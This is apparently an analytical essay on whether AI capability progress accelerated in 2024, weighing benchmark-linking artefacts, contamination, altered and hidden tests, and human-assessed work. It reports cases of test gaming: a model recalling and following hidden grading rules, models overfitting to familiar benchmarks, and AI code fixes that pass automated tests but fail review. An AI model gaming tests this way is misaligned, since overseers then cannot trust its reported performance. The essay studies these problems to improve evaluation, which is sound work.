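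Different methods of linking school tests can make the same children's learning appear to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which method is right. School testers may also have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

Matching old and new AI models is especially difficult because newer models are usually more capable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried grouping models by whether they were recent enough to have been trained on a benchmark. In a dataset of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks were old enough that every model could have been trained on them. In a dataset of 69 models, the older group consisted of a few weak models, with no equally capable newer ones to compare them with.

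As a result, the estimated effect for GSM8K was +1.7 when every question counted equally and −0.8 when more precise estimates counted more. Xiao and Cheng got a stable estimate only for a benchmark that came out midway through the period, when the two groups overlapped in ability. They therefore compared original questions with reworded ones, which doesn't require matching different models.

Zhu tested the ten benchmarks that connect old and new models on the price study's scale. Nine had enough data to compare models by calendar year of release, and six of these worked differently for newer models, including MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Leaked questions could cause this, but so could other differences between models from different years. The results also depend on how models are grouped, since WeirdML and OTIS Mock AIME passed the calendar-year test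 but failed when Zhu compared models from before and after each benchmark's release.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six benchmarks. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models changed. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the price of a given level of capability fell by 59% a year with all ten benchmarks and by 32% without the six. With a method that allowed for errors in those estimates, the difference was smaller and too uncertain to confirm.

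This doesn't test the 2024 speed-up, because the price series starts in January 2025 and the average capability of models on sale rose by nearly the same amount in both versions. But it shows that a stable ranking isn't enough to support a claim about pace.

### How a steeper benchmark can exaggerate progress

A benchmark's discrimination determines how large a capability change the fit assigns to a given change in score. Suppose a new benchmark's true discrimination is 1.5, but the fit treats it as 1. If a model's score rises from 27% to 50%, an increase of about 1 in log-odds, the fit gives a capability gain of about 1 unit. The true gain is 1/1.5, or about 0.67 units, so the fit overstates it by half.

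If every newer benchmark had this error and no older one did, steady progress of 8 points a year would look like a speed-up to 12. The newer benchmarks' discrimination would have to be underestimated by a factor of nearly 1.9 to produce the full rise to 15.

A benchmark's high discrimination causes no error when the fit estimates it correctly. Scores on such a benchmark rise quickly, but the fit divides the rise by the steeper slope. If the fit underestimates the slope, it overstates the gain. Regularisation, the penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme, makes this more likely because it pulls slopes towards zero.

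### Lewis's case for a measurement artefact

In August 2026, Lewis used Epoch AI's code to compare benchmarks from before 2024 with later ones. The later ones had about 1.5 times as much discrimination on average, and about twice as much without regularisation. If the unregularised ratio is the true one, regularisation would exaggerate gains on the newer benchmarks by about a third relative to the older ones, and steady progress of 8 points a year would look like 10.7. By this rough calculation, regularisation could account for less than half of the speed-up.

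Lewis's main argument is that the new benchmarks could have tilted the index towards the strengths of reasoning models. Many of these benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at, and they appeared at about the same time as those models. This tilt would appear in the fit partly as higher capability in newer models and partly as higher discrimination in newer benchmarks.

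Epoch AI's other measures loosely fit this account. WeirdML, which shows no speed-up, is a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, so Lewis treats it as a rough negative control, a case where the artefact should be absent. In the mathematics index, the oldest benchmark has 30–40% less discrimination than the newer ones, and the speed-up looks smaller than in the ECI. Lewis acknowledges that the mathematics comparison may be wishful thinking.

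Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive". The dividing line at 2024 was arbitrary, and some release dates came from his own web searches. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the fit could still be measuring capability correctly. The older ones may also have misleadingly low slopes, because most of the test results come from recent models, whose scores on easy benchmarks are bunched near the maximum.

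WeirdML is also a weak control because it should show no speed-up under either explanation. New benchmarks could not have created one there, and a narrow gain would not reach it because reinforcement learning has not focused on WeirdML's restricted setting. A tilt towards reasoning is not necessarily a distortion, either. If more advanced work requires more reasoning, an index of capability should arguably give reasoning more weight at higher levels.

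A more direct test would be to rate every benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires, then refit the index with a constant balance between reasoning and other tests. If a shift in that balance caused the speed-up, most of the speed-up should disappear. Denain, who co-wrote the paper behind the ECI, commented on a draft of Lewis's essay, though that doesn't imply agreement. Neither Epoch AI nor METR rebutted the published essay in the discussion beneath it.

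### The join between METR's short and long tasks

METR's time horizon seems less vulnerable to this problem, because METR aims to test every model on the same tasks. But Lewis argues that a similar distortion could arise within the task suite. About a quarter of the tasks are short, single software actions, and most of the others are longer tasks from a separate collection called HCAST.

A long task may require many correct actions in a row. If a model gets each action right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. If it improves to 95% per action, it completes the task 60% of the time. In log-odds, the model gains 0.75 on the single action and 1.02 on the ten-step task, so the longer task shows a larger difference between the two versions of the model.

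METR's method fits one slope to each AI model's results across all tasks. If the long tasks have higher discrimination, steady progress will look slow while models master the short tasks and faster once they reach the long ones. METR's overall scores do start rising faster at about 25%, where the short tasks end.

Lewis finds further evidence in an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6. Changing all its failures on short tasks to successes *lowers* its estimated time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This would make sense if METR's method were fitting one slope to two kinds of task that need different slopes.

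If that is right, the ECI and the time horizon may have sped up together in 2024 because both moved to tests that separate reasoning models more sharply. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human completion time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Their fuller model instead uses

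log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

where β is the same for every AI model and task. It predicts a task's difficulty from the human time with a flexible curve, then allows individual tasks and families of related tasks to be easier or harder than their length suggests.

The model also treats repeated attempts as partly redundant. If attempts were independent, an AI model should always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks, but this happened on 83%. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

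Much of the improvement in predictions came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, because the fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

A flat stretch can make steady progress look like a burst. Suppose a model's ability rises by 2 units of difficulty a year, and each doubling of human time adds 1 unit outside the flat stretch and 0.2 units inside it. Outside the stretch, the model's time horizon doubles every six months. If the stretch runs from 2 minutes to 30, it contains almost four doublings but adds less than 0.8 units of difficulty, so the model crosses it in under five months. Its time horizon then goes back to doubling every six months.

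Leading models crossed this range in 2023 and 2024, so correcting the horizons for the flat stretch should make them rise faster in those years and reduce the contrast with the later pace. However, the contrast remains when progress is measured in units of ability. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's original horizons, a closer match than the corrected horizons achieved.

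METR's published horizons therefore behave much like a direct measure of ability on its tasks. When the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months to four, ability began to improve roughly twice as fast, and the easy doublings between 2 and 30 minutes do not account for this change. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model does not use release dates, so it does not assume the exponential trend, and they do not dispute that trend.

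The same problem could return as evaluators add longer tasks. The longest tasks in METR's current suite take humans about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If difficulty were nearly flat between 40 and 200 hours, models that could do 40-hour tasks would soon be able to do 200-hour ones, and their horizons would appear to accelerate even if their ability kept improving at the same pace.

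Their reanalysis uses the same β for short and long tasks, so it doesn't settle Lewis's argument about the join between them. Using separate values of β for the single actions and the HCAST tasks would test the argument directly. If Lewis is right, the 2024 speed-up in ability should then shrink or disappear.

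## Comparing familiar tests with altered, fresh and hidden ones

Refitting an index compares its benchmarks only with one another, so it misses preparation that helps newer models on all of them. Evaluators can look for this preparation by testing models on tasks they could not have practised for in the same way.

### What each comparison can detect

An evaluator can change a familiar task, write new tasks after a model's training has ended, or keep a test set private.

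| Comparison | What a lower score suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks with changed requirements | The model relies on remembered answers, or on habits tied to the original tasks | Practice on the same kind of task |
| Tasks written after training | The training data contained the old items or close copies of them | Practice on the same kind of task |
| Private test set | Developers trained on the public items, or chose between models by their scores on them | Practice on the same kind of task, and flaws that outsiders cannot inspect |

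A lower score suggests these things only if the new tasks are as hard as the old ones. Altering a familiar task preserves most of its difficulty, but even a small extra requirement can make it harder for everyone.

A model that does equally well on the original and altered versions of a test may still have a narrow skill. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 2,852 recorded solutions to synthetic command-line tasks. The researchers had screened the tasks for overlap with test items, yet the model still improved by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Because it had no leaked answers to rely on, it would probably keep most of this gain if someone reworded the benchmark. The model also improved by 11.7% on a test of office automation, but its training tasks came from 25 professional fields, so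 that test may also have been close to its training.

Private tests have a different weakness, which is that their scores are hard to compare with scores on public tests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from private company code. Eight combinations of model and software attempted each task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's coding tool, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. That is far below the top scores on many public coding tests, but these tasks may be harder, and ten are too few for a precise estimate.

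A better design is to write one large batch of tasks, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Both halves are equally hard on average, so any later gap in scores between them must come from publication or chance. Evaluators would still have to limit how often they use the private half, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

### Small changes to familiar software tasks

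*MaxxBench* (Lo and Lo, 2026) tests coding agents, which are AI models that edit and run code on their own, on altered tasks. The originals come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks based on 91 open-source projects. These tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, which limits leakage, as Epoch AI points out. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks and updated the solutions and tests to match. Many agents' scores fell sharply, although some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames.

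*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The last column below gives each drop in log-odds, the scale the ECI's formula uses.

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 altered tasks | Drop | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 0.89 |

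The models had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. If all the attempts were independent, each drop would have a standard error of about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The paper concludes that leading models may overfit to specific benchmarks.

The altered tasks could also be harder. If the changes added the same difficulty for every model, the ECI's formula would predict equal drops in log-odds. The two drops differ by 0.26, less than the standard error of that difference, so the results are compatible with overfitting, harder tasks, or both. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE existed would help distinguish these explanations. If its score fell just as far, the altered tasks would be harder for every model, but if its score didn't fall, overfitting would more likely explain the newer models' drops.

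### Hidden rules and leaked questions

*Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (Schaeffer and Räuker, 2026) reports that a model knew rules it had not been given, which difficulty cannot explain. In 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, K3.1 Pro referred to grading rules that appear only in the benchmark's hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

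*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found a weaker version of the same pattern. An AI judge checked whether the models stated hidden rules that were missing from the instructions and from anything they had read while working. While solving the tasks, K3.1 Pro stated such rules on nine of 63 and K3 on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions and wrote the first words of the reasoning for them, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six.

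K3's results give a rough idea of how often a good guess or a mistake by the judge produces a match. In one task, which requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, K3.1 Pro stated all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbooks give standard ranges for choirs, so that match alone would be weak evidence. Another case is harder to explain by guessing. While calculating the radioactivity of a food sample, K3.1 Pro saw a physical reason to apply an extra correction but decided against it because of a prohibition that its instructions did not contain. Its answer passed the hidden test.

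These counts do not show how much the recalled rules raised the model's score. If K3.1 Pro solved all nine tasks only because it knew the rules, that knowledge would account for 14 percentage points of its score. The effect could be much smaller, or larger if the model also used rules without stating them.

The two Kimi models are useful to compare because they share most of their training. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which came out in July 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Their developer, Moonshot, used much more computing power for reinforcement learning on the newer model, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3.1 Pro therefore probably learned the hidden rules during the later training, though this does not show whether Moonshot included the tests deliberately.

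Test items can also be in the pretraining data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models, which have only been pretrained, a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model continue writing after its answer. It counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which had appeared in the input.

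Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling in one of the originals. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of science questions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval, but the DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced only 9% and 7%.

The researchers then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. MiMo lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost less than 1.5 each. The penalty is deliberately harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked item without the leak. ERNIE's GSM8K score, for example, drops from 91% to 17%, which almost certainly understates its ability at school-level mathematics. But a model can also benefit from test data without ever writing it out,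 so finding no leaked items does not prove that the training data contained none.

### Do leading closed models have the same problem?

The reproduction included no leading closed models. Two of its methods are also hard to use on such models, because their developers do not usually release the base models and generally do not let outsiders write the start of the private reasoning.

There is evidence that another benchmark, the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, leaked into the training of closed models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both flawed tests and training leakage as reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which OpenAI had published only 18 months earlier. The contamination analysis covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the concern extends to three leading American developers.

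Closed models would not necessarily lose 13 to 16 points on altered DeepSWE tasks, because SWE-bench Verified uses old bugs whose solutions are public, whereas DeepSWE's makers tried to avoid that kind of exposure. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If leaderboards did this for several generations of models, outsiders could see whether the gap between the two scores was growing.

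### When a gap makes progress look faster

A gap between familiar and altered tests means the familiar score is too high. The gap makes progress look faster only if it grows from one generation of models to the next. The following example uses points on a capability scale and three models released a year apart.

| Model | Familiar test | Altered test, constant gap | Altered test, growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
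| A | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| B | 108 | 103 | 103 |
| C | 123 | 118 | 111 |

On the familiar test, progress speeds up from 8 points a year to 15. If the gap between familiar and altered scores stays at 5 points, progress on the altered test speeds up by the same amount, even though every familiar score is inflated. If the gap grows from 5 points to 12 between B and C, progress on the altered test stays at 8 points a year, and the whole speed-up comes from overfitting. If the gap grows only to 8.5 points, overfitting accounts for half of the speed-up.

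Gaps in percentage points can be misleading here because the index uses a log-odds scale. A fall from 60% to 50% is 0.41 in log-odds, while a fall from 95% to 85% is 1.21. If the gap stays at 10 percentage points as the higher score rises from 60% to 95%, it triples in log-odds.

The MaxxBench drops would be large enough to matter if they were common. Dividing a drop in log-odds by the benchmark's slope converts it to ECI points. If DeepSWE's slope is between ARC-AGI's 0.21 and WeirdML's 0.08, the two drops equal between 3 and 11 ECI points. The 2024 speed-up added about 7 points a year. If a gap of this size had appeared on most benchmarks within one year, it could explain much of that year's extra progress. To explain a sustained speed-up, the gap would have to keep growing by about 7 points every year.

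No one can calculate that growth from the MaxxBench reproduction, because it includes no earlier generation of either model. The two Kimi models do suggest growing exposure, but they come from one developer, and their results show recall of the rules, not how much exposure changed their scores. Both models also came out in 2026, so their training cannot explain the bend in 2024.

### Giving every model the same preparation

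Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did find that newer models had gained more from practice. Models from after November 2023 lost their lead on MMLU and GSM8K once every model had received the same task-specific training. That date is close to the bend in the ECI, but the researchers chose it as the dividing line, and they could not train the closed models that set ECI records.

Their remedy works because practice helps less the more a model has already had. Suppose an old model scores 50% on a type of question it has hardly practised, and a new model scores 62% after extensive practice. An evaluator then trains both on the same large set of practice questions and retests them. If the scores become 63% and 64%, most of the new model's 12-point lead came from practice. If they become 56% and 67%, the new model still leads by 11 points, an advantage that this practice does not supply.

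A model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions will do well on new ones too, so altered or fresh questions alone will not reveal the advantage it gained from practice. Training the older model on the same type of question before comparing the two can reveal that advantage.

Wang and Heckel later applied the same idea to reasoning models by giving them a short round of reinforcement learning on the test's own questions. Either kind of preparation can also remove a real difference between models, because practice at solving equations can make a model better at solving them, which benefits customers who use it.

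The adjusted scores therefore measure how well models perform after the same preparation, which can differ from how useful they are on the day of release. To test the 2024 speed-up, researchers could prepare record-setting models from before and after it in the same way and compare the slopes. Outsiders cannot do this with most of those models because they do not have the weights. A weaker test would give each model the same worked examples in its prompt, which would remove differences in familiarity with the format but probably not the effects of long training.

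### A new test that lasted eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trial and error. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to verified results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

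The same model's scores differ by almost 30 points between the two setups, so comparing the 100% with the launch scores would mix progress in the model with changes in the software around it. The standard scores are the fairer comparison, and they still rose about 70 points in eight months.

Even so, a score can rise rapidly on one test without an equally rapid rise in capability. On the logistic curve, going from 1% to 70.3% is an increase of 5.5 in log-odds. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI puzzles, that would equal 26 ECI points, or about 21 months of progress at 15 points a year. With a steeper slope of 0.55, it would equal 10 points, or eight months of progress. A slope that steep is plausible if all the games reward the same ability, such as exploring efficiently, because a model that acquires it can suddenly play most of them.

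The test also stopped being fresh when it launched. Developers could not have trained the models scored in March for the published benchmark. By November, they had had eight months to build similar games, train models on them and adjust their software. Keeping the scored games private prevents a model from memorising the solutions, but not this kind of practice.

The rapid saturation shows that the skill was achievable with current methods, and two developers reached a high level on the standard setup. The gains could be part of a general acceleration, in which better models learn unfamiliar games as a side effect. They could equally be narrow, because developers trained models for a published target. Evaluators could help to distinguish these explanations by testing models on new games with different controls and goals before developers could prepare.

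Benchmark makers usually look for tasks that current models fail, so a very low score at launch partly reflects that choice. A series of launch scores near zero therefore does not mean that models have made no progress on unfamiliar work, and the rapid rises that follow do not measure how fast models improve at such work.

### Could developers train for METR's tasks?

METR's time horizon depends heavily on the HCAST tasks, whose descriptions are public. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this makes the measure easy to train for, even by accident. In 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, but only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. Many of those were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning projects, two fields that OpenAI had openly targeted for its coding models. The essay warns that METR measures the same skills developers already want to improve, but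 does not accuse them of aiming at METR's results.

METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much the choice of tasks can affect a model's measured time horizon. The model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours and this pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training for them because of the potential for misuse. If so, a gap in cybersecurity training lowered the model's estimated horizon for software work in general.

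A rough calculation shows how large the opposite effect could be. METR's suite then had 170 tasks, and in Lewis's analysis, success on an extra 6% of tasks was associated with about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, two extra successes would lengthen the horizon by about 15%, and turning all 14 tasks from failures into successes would add 1.4 doublings. METR's horizon doubled about 3.3 times between October 2024 and November 2025, or once every four months. Without those 1.4 doublings, it would have doubled about once every seven months, close to the earlier pace of once every eight months.

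That is an extreme case, because better models would have solved some of the tasks without targeted training. If such training accounted for half of them, the doubling time would still be about five months. But the calculation covers only these 14 tasks, and HCAST's published descriptions include many others. METR has since added more long tasks, which reduces the influence of each one.

Two METR employees replied in the discussion beneath the essay, but neither addressed training on the published descriptions. One, writing in a personal capacity, showed that the exponential trend also appears when a very different curve replaces the logistic one. The other, who co-wrote METR's original paper, disagreed with some of the essay's claims but agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons for caution. The essay's author accepted that the curve mattered less than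 expected but still considered the overlap with developers' priorities the more serious problem.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin raises a more specific concern, that solutions to the test tasks have leaked. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Because the groups differ in size, the group counts do not show what share of individual tasks is at risk. Witkin infers that models have almost certainly seen the solutions. This is likely for solutions on popular web pages, but a model that has seen a solution may not remember it.

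Witkin argues that such leaks affect the trend as well as the individual horizons, because they make some tasks easier and leave others unchanged. The benefit may grow with each generation because newer models memorize more of their training data. The tasks with public solutions may also be concentrated at certain lengths, in which case horizons would rise quickly as models reached those lengths and more slowly afterwards. If neither is true, old and new models benefit about equally, and the leaks lengthen every horizon without changing the doubling time. METR could check by altering the exposed tasks and running models from 2023 to 2026 on both versions.

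## Checking work that is hard to benchmark

A program can score altered and hidden tests, just as it can score familiar ones. Much paid work has no such scoring rule. A new research direction may take a year to succeed or fail. A software change can work perfectly and still cause trouble for the people who maintain the rest of the code. An argument in philosophy has no answer key. Work is hard to benchmark when its results are slow to appear, when its quality depends on taste or knowledge of the setting, or when a person has to assess it.

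Benchmarks mostly leave out work that is hard to check. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's time horizon, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Reinforcement learning favours the same kinds of tasks. If the measured acceleration comes from training on them, progress on hard-to-check work should have stayed closer to its earlier pace. However, developers also pay experts to grade some hard-to-check work, so training doesn't leave it out entirely.

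### A low score does not mean a slow pace

Testing models at one date measures how capable they are, and testing them at two dates measures how fast they are improving. Showing that improvement has accelerated takes at least three dates, but most studies of hard-to-check work have only one.

Suppose this year's models score 20 points lower in judgment than in coding. The important question is whether this gap has grown, as with the gap between familiar and altered tests. If it was always 20 points, progress in judgment sped up as much as progress in coding. Finding out requires testing earlier models as well as this year's.

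METR's original time-horizon paper rated its tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as mistakes that cannot be undone, resources that every attempt uses up, and success that is hard to measure. Messiness lowered the AI models' success rates more than it hindered people, but the models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

This is some evidence that the gain isn't narrow, but it dates from early 2025 and covers few models released after the 2024 bend. METR also needed a definite pass or fail for every task, so even its messiest tasks were tidier than typical office work.

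### METR's tests of judgment

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. They also added more open-ended tasks, some of which test the judgment needed to automate AI research.

In one of these, AI models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. If both statements are true, the bar is presumably lower than practical usefulness to METR.

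The change in grades is better evidence about the pace of progress than the absence of useful designs is. If a design needed 70 points out of 100 to be useful, models could improve from 20 points to 65 in a year without producing a useful one. The grades clearly improved between the two dates they cover, but they don't show whether improvement was faster than in the year before. Nobody knows how large the step is from one grade to the next, either.

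Graders' standards can also shift. A researcher who has read many AI-written designs may become stricter, or may start to find their usual faults normal. METR could address this by collecting designs from models released in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, shuffling them, and asking staff to grade them without knowing which model wrote each one. This would give grades for four years of models by the same standard, enough to look for a change in the pace of progress.

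In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR had tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on it a few weeks earlier, so METR could in principle measure a trend by running older models on the same arguments. The reported comparison with people shows only how well models performed, not how quickly they are improving.

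METR's tests of unreleased models show a similar divide between checkable and open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that none of the public models METR tried had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged the model roughly on trend overall.

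METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which an AI agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. Research reports are closer to ordinary professional work than software puzzles are, but someone has to decide what makes one report better than another.

By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of these conclusions before METR signed off on it.

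A jump in verifiable skills is much easier to establish than a jump in other skills, so METR's wording doesn't necessarily mean that only verifiable skills jumped. A model that trains a network in less time gets a better score, but it may take several expert readers to confirm that a model makes wiser choices in an open-ended project. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

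### Research taste

Several groups have tried to measure judgment by comparing AI models' preferences with those of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them. The researchers themselves agree with the benchmark's labels on an estimated 77% of its 92 pairs, while Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%.

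Guessing would produce 50%, so the model is 10 points above chance and people are 27 points above it. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between the model and people is probably real, but it was measured at only one date, and its size depends on how the pairs were selected. Baig and colleagues let researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only comparisons about which they felt strongly confident, which are likely to be the ones people do best on.

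Human disagreement also makes any trend harder to detect. Suppose the label on a pair is wrong one time in five, and models improve from choosing the truly better proposal 60% of the time to choosing it 80% of the time. Their measured agreement with the labels rises only from 56% to 68%, so a real gain of 20 points appears as 12. Any measured speed-up would shrink in the same proportion, but the error from having few pairs would not, so evaluators would need many more comparisons to detect a speed-up than they would on a test with an answer key.

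*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used later publications as the reference, so it didn't need judges. Six AI models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the researchers measured how closely the proposals matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but fell far short on concrete approaches.

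All six models are recent, so this study also cannot show a trend over time. It measures how closely proposals resemble what people did, which is not quite the same as good taste. It would count an excellent proposal as a miss if nobody ran the experiment, and could credit a mediocre one that was fashionable. Researchers could extend the method backwards by giving older models literature that ended in 2023 or 2024. Those earlier tests would not be fair for newer models, because their training data may include the papers they are supposed to predict.

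### Developers working with AI

Trials of people at work measure whether AI helps with a whole job, including the parts that benchmarks leave out. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

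The trial ran in the first half of 2025, roughly a year after the bend in the ECI. Rapid progress on coding benchmarks had not yet made these developers faster on their own code. But one trial measures the effect at only one time. AI might have slowed them down even more in 2024, in which case it was already becoming more useful.

METR then ran a follow-up, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially. The raw estimates were uncertain. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

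Both intervals include no effect, but the true benefit was probably larger than the raw estimates. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

For example, suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the total time. If developers keep 20 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining 80 tasks is only 12.5%.

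Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer might supervise three agents on tasks that would each take an hour by hand. If each agent takes two hours, the time per task doubles, but the developer finishes three hours' work in two.

Both problems probably get worse as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it and more likely to give tasks to agents. Comparing the two trials therefore supports the claim that AI became more useful, but probably understates how quickly. There is also no comparable trial from 2023 or 2024 to show whether the gain was faster than before.

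METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer design that deals with the problem of withheld tasks. Everyone works on the same task, and METR randomly chooses which AI model each person uses. In the pilot, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

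Both groups use AI, so nobody has a reason to avoid the trial for fear of working without it. Repeating the task with a third generation of models would show whether the gain from the second generation to the third was larger than the gain from the first to the second. But the pilot compares only two generations on one task, and its result, a script's running time, can be checked by a program. It therefore measures how useful AI is to people doing checkable work, which is only part of the question.

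### Code reviewers and paying clients

METR directly compared automatic scoring of software with human assessment by asking maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review AI-written fixes to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automated tests. Some broke the project's conventions, some damaged unrelated code, and some didn't solve the problem. The AI agents couldn't revise their fixes in response to comments, as human contributors normally do, so maintainers might have accepted more after another round.

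This study does show change over time, because it included agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The share of fixes that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the automated score, with a difference of about 10 percentage points a year. METR considered this difference only suggestive.

Human-assessed quality could have sped up even if acceptance grew more slowly than the automated score. If maintainers always accept half of the code that passes automated grading, acceptance grows half as fast as the automated score but still speeds up whenever the score does. For example, when the score rises from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises from 20% to 30%. To test whether acceptance also sped up in 2024, METR would need maintainers to review enough code from models released before then.

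The Remote Labor Index extends human assessment to many kinds of freelance work, including design, animation, architecture and data analysis. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay. Human assessors compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%).

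That score is more than a year old and provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It is mainly useful as a baseline, since later agents can attempt the same projects. The pace of progress is also hard to judge from scores this low. A rise from 2.5% to 10% would still leave nine projects in ten unfinished, but in log-odds it would be as large as a rise from 50% to 81% on an ordinary benchmark.

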